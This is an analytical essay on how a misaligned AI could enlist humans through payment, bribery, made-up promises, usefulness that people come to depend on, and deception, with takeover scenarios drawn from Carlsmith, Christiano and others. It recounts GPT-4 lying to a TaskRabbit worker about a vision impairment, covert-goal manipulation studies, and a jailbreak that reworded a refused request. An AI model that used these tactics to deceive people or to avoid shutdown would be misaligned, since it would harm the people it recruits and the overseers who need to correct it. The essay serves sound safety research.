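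RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch and more than 776,000 by July. In early December, its homepage advertised 787,000 profiles, so growth has almost stopped. A profile takes minutes to create and is weak evidence that its owner would turn up. But hundreds of thousands of people signed up to a site that promoted itself entirely on the idea that their customer might be a machine. The person in Porto walked in circles without knowing why.

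### AI systems as employers

An employee in a standing job is more useful to an AI than people hired for single errands, because the employee learns the building, holds the keys, signs for deliveries and needs less explanation each week. But an employee also sees much more than a courier does and has more time to question it.

Luna's shop, Andon Market, is the best-documented case of an AI managing staff over months. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours and hired the staff. It advertised on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. Fortune (2026) reports two full-time workers, while a part-timer told Pirate Wires that three people were hired. Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, whose agent, Mona, received a lease, a budget and full authority over operations,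 according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, its lead agent wrote the advertisement, screened and interviewed the applicants, and made the offers, all by itself.

Luna was good at hiring but weak at supervision. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but lost track of it, and responded with warnings and extra training. Eventually Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* adds that the agent first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further prompting. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thinks a human manager would have acted much sooner.

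The job suited some of the staff. The part-timer told Pirate Wires it was the easiest they had ever had and called their boss "a damn near non-entity". Others hated it, and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes the words "nauseating and disgusting". When two doctors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline and the employee had no authority to take their money. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

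Nobody had to accept AI rule to take these jobs. But Luna does not account for all of that cooperation, because Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the pay. A worker could trust the company without deciding whether to trust the agent. It is also unclear how long Luna's weaknesses will last. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and better memory could fix a fault like forgetting an attendance policy. An AI that employed people for a secret purpose would need much more ability than Luna has shown, since it would have to run the business for months with no one reminding it of its own rules.

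It would probably also need a company. In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), which the JURIST commentary revisits, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a firm that replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until nobody owns it. He argued that corporate law did not rule this out and that outsiders would hardly notice. Anyone such a firm hired would have an ordinary contract with an ordinary company. In practice, though, the firm would still need human officers, who would be accountable for what it did.

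### What money has bought for people with bad aims

Criminals and intelligence services have paid strangers for much longer than AI agents have, and their record better shows what people will do for money when the request is plainly improper.

*It's All about the Benjamins* (Christin, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) tested how much people must be paid to break a basic rule of computer security. Through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the researchers paid people at home to download a program and run it for an hour. Participants could not check whether the program was harmless. The researchers raised the payment each week. At one cent, 22 percent of the people who viewed the task ran the program, and at one dollar 43 percent did. As the payment rose, more of those who ran it understood the risk. The task description presented the program as part of a university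 project, which may have reassured people, and a home computer matters less to its owner's employer than a work computer does. Even so, the researchers got strangers to run unknown code for a dollar or less, without having to persuade them to support a cause.

A market for such services existed well before RentAHuman. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found that about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as creating accounts in bulk.

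Bribing an insider can provide access that an outsider lacks. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid customer support workers outside the United States to copy customer records. The theft exposed the names, addresses, images of identity documents and account histories of 69,461 people. The criminals used this information to impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into sending them money. Coinbase put the likely cost at $180 million to $400 million. The support workers were fairly junior, and nothing suggests that they sympathized with the criminals.

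The same case shows how bribery can fail. Coinbase had already caught and fired some of the workers for looking at records they had no reason to open. When the criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet, the company refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. Anyone who had taken a bribe, or knew someone who had, could now make far more by informing on the criminals. An AI that bribed insiders would face a severe form of this problem, because it would be hiring people who had just shown they would betray an employer for money, and governments could outbid it with cash and immunity from prosecution.

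Some people refuse such offers. In 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov offered a Tesla employee a million dollars to install malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and agents arrested Kriuchkov a few weeks later.

Each improper offer therefore carries a risk for whoever makes it, and the risks add up. If each person an AI tries to bribe independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 100 people does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A plan that needs a single hired helper, like the laboratory worker in one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenarios, runs the risk once, whereas a plan that needs a bribed official in every ministry is very likely to be reported. The calculation does not apply to a courier with a sealed box, who has nothing to report.

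Clients have hired people they never met to carry out sabotage in Europe. After European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officials in 2022, Russian services relied more on people they found through messaging apps. Dylan Earl, a British man of about twenty, took instructions online from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and arranged an arson attack in March 2024 on a London warehouse that held goods bound for Ukraine. The fire did around a million pounds of damage. In messages that prosecutors showed the court, Earl's contact complained that Earl's group had acted without approval and could not expect payment for the attack. Earl was sentenced to 17 years. In Lithuania, prosecutors said that a Ukrainian teenager had set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in May 2024 for a promised 10,000 euros and a BMW. Police arrested him on his way to Latvia, where he was to carry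 out another attack.

These helpers cost little, and their clients could tolerate losing them. They also acted at the wrong time, left evidence on their phones and went to prison. A client who wants disorder may accept this. An AI trying to build something would get less from such people, because work like running a power station needs people who are punctual, discreet and reachable. Cases like these may also make paid helpers look clumsier than they are, because the public learns mostly about those the police have caught.

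Police attention would also affect an AI differently from a foreign intelligence service. Moscow can deny involvement, and its officers are out of reach. An AI runs on computers in particular buildings, and investigators who traced the money to it could ask the owner to switch it off. Getting it shut down would be much harder if it had copied itself elsewhere or its owner had come to rely on it.

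### Promises and allies

An AI with no money could still promise to pay people after it has won. It could offer a clerk a fortune, or a minister a high position. If the AI doesn't intend to pay, the offer is deception as well as payment.

The value of a promise to the clerk depends on how likely the AI is to win and how likely it is to pay once it has won. If the clerk puts the chance of victory at 1 percent and the chance of payment after victory at 10 percent, a promise of a million dollars is worth 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 dollars on average. That is half of what the technician could have in cash today, and the clerk may go to prison if the plan fails. As the AI grows stronger, it becomes more likely to win but may well become less likely to pay afterward.

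The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two states may fail to reach a bargain they would both prefer to fighting, because one is growing stronger and cannot commit itself not to demand more later. The other state knows this and may fight while it still can. A person who helps an AI gain power is in an even worse position than that state, because the help itself makes the AI strong enough to ignore what it promised in return.

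People usually solve this problem with courts. Thomas Schelling noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the right to be sued benefits a company, because nobody would lend to it or trade with it if they could not take it to court. An AI agent has no legal identity, so it cannot be sued. It could act through a company, but a contract depends on courts to enforce it, and the promise concerns a time when the AI might control the courts. A helper also cannot simply inspect the AI's intentions, since even its developers cannot do so reliably.

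An AI could still use the methods of people who trade without courts. It could pay part of the reward in advance, leave money with a third party that both sides trust, or build up a record of keeping small promises. RentAHuman's escrow holds payments for errands in this way. None of these methods works well for a reward that the AI could provide only after taking over. Any sensible misaligned AI would pay promptly while it still needed people, so a record of prompt payment is weak evidence that it would pay afterward.

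People have made such bargains anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, collected three historical examples in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and within three years had brought down the Aztec Empire, which had millions of people. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean with a few thousand. Kokotajlo argues that their technology was better than their opponents' but not overwhelmingly so, that they knew little about the places they invaded, and that they owed much of their success to diplomatic and strategic cunning. He concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a much larger society, so a takeover by an AI with modest advantages is less far-fetched than it may sound.

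Local allies did most of the fighting in the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The people of Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had surrounded and fought for decades, first attacked Cortés and then joined him. At the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other allies. The Tlaxcalans wanted the Aztecs gone, and they did not need to believe that the king of Spain had a right to rule Mexico to fight alongside the Spaniards. An AI might similarly find rival states or companies that are each willing to accept its help against the other and confident of staying in charge.

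The comparison is disputed, and parts of it do not carry over. Smallpox killed a large share of the Aztec capital's people in 1520, and many historians attribute much of the conquest to disease. Disease cannot explain Albuquerque's victories, though, because the people of the Indian Ocean ports had long lived with the same illnesses as Europeans. A more awkward difference is that the Tlaxcalans had good reason to think a few hundred hungry foreigners would remain dependent on them. They had fought the Spaniards and seen them bleed, and they knew the Spaniards needed food and porters. They could not foresee that ships would keep arriving from Spain, whereas someone considering an alliance with an AI today has at least read that it might outgrow its allies.

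The Spanish crown kept some of its promises to Tlaxcala. It excused the Tlaxcalans from certain taxes and let them govern their own towns, and in 1591 it recruited 400 Tlaxcalan families to settle its dangerous northern frontier in return for further privileges. The crown still needed them as soldiers and colonists, but as that need shrank over the following centuries, officials and settlers gradually took away many of the privileges. If an AI treated its human allies the same way, they would be safe only until machines could replace them.

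Careful reasoning of this kind may matter less than it should. Americans reported losing more than 6 billion dollars to investment fraud in 2024, according to the FBI, mostly to strangers whose promises they could have discredited with ten minutes of checking. An AI's promise would not have to convince a game theorist if enough people wanted the reward badly, and some of the hundreds of millions of people it could write to would say yes.

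## Being so useful that people keep the system running

An AI that already saves people money has less need to promise them future rewards. They keep it running because it is useful to them now, and they may do so without liking or trusting it.

### How people come to need a system

Suppose a haulage company lets an AI plan its delivery routes. In the first month the AI cuts the fuel bill, and the company could still go back to its human planners immediately. Within a year, the company has let most of them go and rearranged its warehouses around the AI's timetable. After three years, the remaining planners are out of practice and nobody updates their old software. To stop using the AI, the company would have to hire and train new staff and deliver late for months. Its managers reached this point through a series of decisions about fuel and wages, without ever having to decide whether AI should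 have power.

Competition makes it harder to stop using the system, even for managers who think the AI is dangerous. To take invented figures, suppose 1,000 companies use the same system and each gains 4 million dollars a year from it. Their combined use creates a 5 percent yearly chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 200 million dollars, and the chance falls in proportion to the number of companies that stop. A company that stops alone gives up 4 million dollars to lower the chance by 0.005 percentage points, which is worth only 10,000 dollars to it. If all 1,000 stopped, each would give up 4 million dollars and avoid an expected loss of 10 million, so every company would benefit if they all stopped, even though each would lose money by stopping alone. The same problem arises with pollution and other harms that many people cause together, and the usual remedy is a rule that binds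 everyone.

### Carlsmith's brilliant chimpanzees

Carlsmith starts with a reason to doubt that anyone would release an AI that was going to seek power. Unsafe products lose customers and money. People would stop flying if engineers couldn't build planes that stayed in the air, and a cleaning robot that killed cats would not sell. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

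Carlsmith argues that a dangerous system can also be very useful. Developers would reject an AI that ignored their instructions, but they can test its behavior only in some situations, and a capable misaligned AI would have a reason to behave well until its release. Developers would weigh the remaining risk against profit, prestige, cures for diseases, military strength and the fear that a rival will release something similar first. They could get many of these benefits even from a misaligned system, which might do good work for years before it did any harm.

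He illustrates this with imaginary chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be much cleverer than people. The scientists keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment. The chimps can design vaccines and clean energy technology, and work out how to win elections and wars. They will do all this for the right rewards, but they don't care about helping people and would take power if it got them more food. Once a pandemic began, the laboratory would come under strong pressure to use them. A politician who refused their advice would lose to one who took it, and companies and armies would face the same choice. As people used the chimps for more things, some of the chimps would find opportunities to seize power.

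This story works even if everyone in it understands the chimps correctly. Carlsmith thinks people might likewise know, or strongly suspect, that an AI would seek power in some circumstances and still use it, because a parent is dying of cancer or a rival country is pulling ahead. This makes dependence more durable than deception. Exposing a forged message ends the help it won, but people who already suspect a system and use it anyway would learn less from having it exposed.

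The example explains why people would start using the chimps better than it explains why they couldn't stop. A laboratory could take one vaccine design, have human scientists test it, and ask the chimps for nothing more. People become dependent when the work is ongoing, such as running a power grid or advising an army through a long war. Carlsmith's business example involves ongoing work, since a company that beats its competitors with the chimps' advice this year will want that advice next year too.

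Competition does not always lower safety standards. Carlsmith points out that drug companies also compete, and that regulation, legal liability and market pressure may have kept their standards up. He expects people to catch some misbehaving AI systems early, for example when a laboratory notices one trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down.

But Carlsmith doubts that such warnings would be enough. Punishing a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems would also make fewer visible mistakes, so developers might conclude that they had solved the problem. Some would carry on even if they knew it wasn't solved. He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem kept growing. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because harm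 from AI could be faster and easier to trace to its source.

### Christiano's world of AI systems watching one another

Carlsmith's argument explains why people might release a dangerous system. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has described what could happen after they release a great many. In the scenario he considers most likely to end in catastrophe, set out in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), AI systems run factories, warehouses and data centres before anything goes wrong. They write most computer code, make most financial trades and would do the fighting in a war. Few people still understand these activities, and those who take part rely on AI to tell them what is going on.

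People who can't follow the reasoning behind a decision can still judge its results. Christiano therefore expects developers to train AI systems increasingly on outcomes, which rewards any system that can make the results look better than they are. He also expects AI to do most of the monitoring of other AI, because humans would be too slow. He doesn't think any of this is necessarily bad, and he expects much of it to happen even if all goes well. But if the systems all wanted to disempower humanity at that point, they would probably succeed.

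People come to depend on AI systems gradually in this scenario, but they could lose control quickly. A misaligned system has good reason to behave while a takeover has no chance of succeeding, since other systems would stop it or report it. If a takeover began to look possible, many systems might change their behaviour at about the same time. Christiano compares this to a coup, which people join when they expect others to join. A war could trigger the change by making it harder for humans to notice and correct problems. Each system that stopped cooperating would then make human control look weaker to the rest.

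He doubts that people would stop in time. He predicted that the public would not give up on language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family. Correcting small failures could even make things worse, because if developers punish a system for every minor offence they catch, it might learn to attempt only something too big for them to correct.

Christiano called these outcomes fairly plausible, with a likelihood in the tens of percent, and expected clear experimental evidence to appear first if the danger is real. His scenario depends on many systems having the same fault. Systems from several companies might not all fail together, although similar training methods could easily produce similar faults.

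### Losing influence when nobody is plotting

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take power. Economies and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and, less obviously, because economies and states need people's work. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and you have money to spend because somebody wants your work too. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output.

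If AI did most of the work, wages would largely disappear, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A strike would achieve little. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to give its citizens a say. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand this work to AI because those that insist on close human oversight will be slower than their rivals. AI systems need no rest and bring no payroll taxes, and a company can copy one for the cost of the computing power. People will also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which will leave fewer human workers to go back to.

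In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have less and less influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford basic necessities even though the economy is rich.

The claim about governments has a partial precedent in oil states. Political scientists have long argued that governments with large oil revenues answer less to their citizens because they need less tax from them. They still disagree about how strong the effect is, and Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as soldiers, nurses and officials. A government that could replace them all with machines would depend on its citizens less than any oil state has.

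Voters could also act while they still have influence, for instance by taxing AI companies heavily or giving every citizen a share in them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would spend some of their profits from automation on shaping laws and public opinion. Persuasion would then play a part even though this account has no scheming AI, but companies run by people could do much of it. They would have to convince voters that automation benefits them, which is much easier than convincing them that AI should rule.

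### Telling a plan from an accident

The haulage company would depend on its AI just as much whether the AI was plotting or was only good at planning routes. An AI with a plan would choose carefully where to be useful. It might take on the payroll of the company that could switch it off, or write code that nobody else could maintain. But ordinary software, which has no plan, has often trapped its users in the same way, so dependence by itself is weak evidence of plotting. It would be more suspicious if an AI did excellent work on everything except the tasks that would make it replaceable, such as writing clear instructions for a human successor.

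An AI that made itself useful so that people would keep it running would usually also have to hide its aims. Its good work would help it do this, because people tend to believe a source that has served them well.

The two kinds of dependence need different remedies. Training an AI to share its developers' aims would remove its plan to make people depend on it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would not prevent the gradual loss of influence, because people could still become unnecessary even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Keeping some human planners' skills current would help in both cases, though the company would have to pay for it every year.

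### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Three days later, the government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

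The government was worried that people would misuse Fable. Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the model refused to review some code for security issues, the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead, and it pointed out the weaknesses. Anthropic later found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same weaknesses.

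Anthropic did not want to withdraw Fable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that the company had resisted requests to do so voluntarily. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not welcome the risk that the government could turn off its products. Anthropic complied the same evening the government ordered it to suspend access. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it objected that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

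Much of the disruption fell on customers, and those abroad had no say in the decision. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously until then. But Fable was only three days old, so hospitals had not had time to abandon their old ways of working. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

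About 100 computer security experts objected in an open letter to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director, and the number of signatories later grew to nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the order took the best models away from people who defend computer networks, while attackers would carry on with whatever they had. "While defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not," one chief executive told SC Media. The haulage companies faced the same problem with their business rivals. The signatories included the heads of security companies, who had a professional interest in getting the models back. Being worse off without Claude was reason enough for them to object, whether or not they thought it deserved anything.

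European politicians objected to depending on the United States, and many called for more European AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug what they control. Earlier that month, the European Commission had proposed a law intended to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Companies had been less willing to pay for independence. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) cites a survey in which 43 percent still put cost and performance ahead of keeping control of their AI at home. If Europe does build its own systems, the power to switch off Europe's AI will shift from Washington towards European governments.

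On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. Mythos remained limited to American organisations the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

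Fable came back with a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models for testing. The protests may have hastened Fable's return, but the new filter and Anthropic's promises could be enough to explain it.

That month, the government also asked OpenAI to release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to approved customers at first, and OpenAI did. A system is easiest to stop before people start using it. The limit disappointed people who were waiting for the model, but it disrupted nobody's work, because nobody had yet built anything around it.

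### OpenAI's pauses and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI interrupted its own work twice in the following months. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pauses mostly delayed OpenAI's own research. Customers kept the existing products, so the pauses were a weak test of whether they could do without them.

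The September pause is still the closest of these cases to what Carlsmith means by correction, because OpenAI acted on something that a model had done. It also fits Christiano's prediction that alarming behaviour would not end the work, since OpenAI stopped for eleven days, added safeguards and carried on. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of any delay would therefore come from people deciding whether to give the order.

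Users resisted more when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, an older model, with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Some had grown attached to GPT-4o, and others had fitted their work around it. They protested loudly, and within days OpenAI brought it back, but only for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed the model again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. Most people had moved to newer models by then, so OpenAI had far fewer customers to lose.

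### Can people still switch AI off?

All these cases show that companies can still switch off a model. Anthropic removed its two best models within hours, and OpenAI halted its most important training for eleven days. Both companies controlled the systems they stopped, and somebody had clear authority to give the order. Neither condition holds for a model that anyone can download, because its developer cannot recall the copies.

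The cases are much weaker evidence about whether people could give up AI altogether, because Fable's users could turn to Opus 4.8 or another company's model, and GPT-4o's users had GPT-5. Christiano, and Kulveit and colleagues, worry about dependence on AI systems in general, and nobody has tried to switch them all off.

Competition between AI companies makes it harder to give up AI, because whoever stops first falls behind, but it also makes any one model easier to remove, because customers can switch to another. A single misaligned AI that relied on its usefulness to keep running would have to stay better than every alternative or make switching very expensive. Being able to switch would protect customers less if the alternatives were misaligned too.

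Organisations could measure how dependent they have become on AI systems before they need to stop using them. Hospitals already rehearse working on paper in case their computers fail. A similar drill with every AI system switched off would show how long staff could manage and which tasks they no longer knew how to do.

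## Deceiving people about who is asking and why

A haulage company that relies on an AI to plan its routes knows that it is using one, but someone who accepts an errand through an app may not know whether the customer is a person, what the errand is for or what the customer plans to do next. An AI that hid these things could get help from many people who would refuse if they understood the request. It would not have to pay them extra for the risk or make itself indispensable first.

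### Identity, purpose and intention

An AI hides its identity when it lets people believe they are dealing with a human. It might sign its messages with a human name, or just not say what it is. This is useful with people who would refuse to work for a machine, and with banks and employers that check who they are dealing with. It may be unnecessary for small errands. People who joined RentAHuman expected AI customers, although the site gave them no reliable way to tell whether a customer was an AI.

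An AI can also hide what a task is for. A technician may know that an AI wrote the work order but not that the new server will hold a copy of the AI made without its owners' approval.

An AI can admit to being an AI and explain each task accurately but still hide what it ultimately intends. A misaligned AI would hide this from the manager who followed its advice on stock.

Each of these deceptions calls for a different check. A video call or a visit may reveal that a customer isn't human. Somebody usually has to see several tasks together to work out a hidden purpose. No check yet reliably reveals a hidden intention, even to developers, who can examine their own system as closely as they like.

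### How dividing the work hides its purpose

On 13 February 2017, two women walked up to Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's airport and smeared the nerve agent VX on his face. He died on the way to hospital. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were filming a prank. By their account, men posing as producers had recruited them separately and paid them to play similar tricks on strangers. Several North Koreans whom the police suspected of organising the attack flew out of Malaysia the same day. North Korea denied involvement.

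Prosecutors argued that the women knew the liquid was dangerous, citing airport camera footage of the two hurrying to the washrooms afterwards. But in March 2019 they dropped the murder charge against Aisyah without explaining why, and weeks later accepted Huong's guilty plea to a lesser charge of causing injury. Both women went home that spring, and no court decided whether they had believed the prank story.

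If they did believe it, they knew every movement the job required and were wrong only about its purpose. They had learned what to expect from the earlier pranks, so the fatal one did not seem unusual.

A planner can also hide a purpose without inventing a story, by splitting the plan into tasks that each look ordinary and giving them to people who don't know one another. The tasks would reveal the plan if seen together, but only the planner sees them all. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an AI agent that helps its user rob a bank. One hired person rents a van, another drives it to an address, and a third teaches the user to pick locks. A customer might have a good reason to request any of these tasks.

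Human planners usually need deputies who know part of the plan and could reveal it. An AI could brief hundreds of helpers by itself and tell each a different story. To keep the stories straight, it would need a better memory than Luna, the agent that ran a shop and lost track of its own attendance policy.

The largest example of divided work is the Manhattan Project, the US government program that built the first atomic bombs. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women, many just out of high school, watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in range. Most of them learned only after the bombing of Hiroshima that their machines had been separating uranium. Soviet spies penetrated the project, but the most damaging leaks came from people who understood the work, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

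An AI would find this hard to copy. The women at Oak Ridge knew they were doing secret war work for their own government, and most of them approved. The government also had fences, guards and the power to punish anyone who talked. Dividing a plan also doesn't make every part of it look harmless, since an official who signs an order handing over a power grid can read what the order says.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

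The best-known case of an AI deceiving a hired helper dates from early 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could gather resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. OpenAI published an excerpt in which the model told a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, that it was not a robot. The center's full transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, shows that people did much of the work.

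The testers told the model to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. They supplied the TaskRabbit account, the fake name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. The model could not yet use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and typed back what appeared on the screen.

The model wrote the advertisement, offered 20 dollars, picked a worker from the list and answered his questions. He opened the account within minutes. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and decided to delegate it to another copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. The researcher deleted that reasoning and wrote in its place that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

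The model went back to the worker, who solved the puzzle, and then a second one appeared. This time he asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was talking to a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then told him it had a vision impairment. He solved the second puzzle, and the model gave him five stars and a 10 percent tip. By then the puzzle had expired, and the researcher ended the test without the model logging in.

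The model came up with the lie itself, since the researcher's hint was only about whom to ask for help. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a newsletter essay, argues that the model had already done its assigned job honestly and that a fair tester would have stopped there. The transcript does show that the worker had opened the account before anyone mentioned robots, and that the model did not complete the whole task alone.

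Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, gave Big Think two possible explanations for the lie. The model may have produced it simply by predicting likely words, or it may have understood that the worker would be more helpful if he thought it was human. The worker ended up with the same false belief in both cases. The model's reasoning before the lie fits the second explanation better, although a system that only predicted words could have produced that reasoning too.

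He had also given most of his help before the model lied to him. He knew he was opening an account and solving a puzzle, but the testers' fake name had hidden the customer's identity from the start. The lie only removed a doubt that the request itself had raised, because few people need to hire someone to read a CAPTCHA.

### Google DeepMind's "Hidden Agenda" tests

The TaskRabbit episode was a single conversation, but Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has run similar tests on groups of volunteers. Its technical report *Gemini* (2023) said only that the models could sometimes deceive or influence people and that the overall results were mixed. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a later model, gives figures for a test called Hidden Agenda.

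The researchers told participants that they would be talking to a chatbot designed to help them learn new things. They secretly gave the chatbot the goal of getting the participant to click a suspicious link, find the email address of a particular paper's first author, or run deliberately unreadable code in their web browser. The participants therefore knew they were talking to an AI but had a false idea of what it was for.

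| Model | Clicked the link | Found the address | Ran the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34% | 9% | 11% |

Running the code is the most worrying of the three acts, and most people refused to do it. But an AI that can talk to anyone could keep asking different people, and at Gemma 2's rate of 11 percent, it would need to ask about nine on average to find one who would run the code. A low rate would matter much more if the AI needed a particular person, such as the administrator of one data centre.

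*Gemma 2* attributes the successes largely to participants' trust in the setting. They came through Prolific, a research recruitment site, and could reasonably assume that a university or company had checked what the chatbot would ask of them. A stranger's chatbot would probably do worse, but one installed by someone's employer might do better.

The published results also don't show how much the secrecy contributed, because they include no group that the chatbot openly asked to click the link. Another test in *Gemma 2* did include a plain request, and people gave about as much of a £20 bonus to charity when a form simply asked them as when a chatbot tried to talk them into it. The Mechanical Turk experiment is not strictly comparable, but people who were openly offered one cent ran an unknown program at least as often as people clicked the link for the chatbots with a secret agenda.

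### Hidden aims in later tests

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI. One group talked to an assistant that worked for their benefit. A second group's assistant had a secret instruction to push a harmful option, and a third group's had the same kind of secret instruction plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

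In the emotional decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases with either manipulative assistant and in 13 percent with the honest one. In the financial decisions the figures were about 60 percent and 28 percent. (The abstract puts the second figure at 35.8 percent, but the effect size in the results fits 28.)

The list of techniques hardly changed how often people switched, but it may have made the assistant's ulterior motives easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 29 percent of participants who used the version with the list mentioned signs of such motives without being asked, compared with 13 percent of those who used the simpler version. Most users of each version still called it helpful.

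These purchases were imaginary, but Akbulut and colleagues tested what people would do with real money. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and had it talk to people in Britain, the United States and India, while a comparison group read cards that argued for the same side. The whole study had 10,101 participants. Those who talked to the model were more likely to sign a petition on a public policy and to stake part of their bonus on an investment plan. They were not significantly more likely to donate to a campaign on the policy or to give up money for a food supplement.

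In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the same covert goal but told it not to deceive people or invent facts. In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear in 30 percent of its replies in the first version and 9 percent in the second. Yet the two versions mostly had similar effects on what people did. An AI with a covert goal may therefore lose little influence by avoiding lies, and it would make fewer false statements that people could catch.

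Neither experiment isolates the effect of secrecy. Sabour's honest assistant had a different aim from the manipulative ones, and the cards in the Google study were one-sided too. A better comparison would give everyone the same AI with the same aim and tell only some of them what that aim is.

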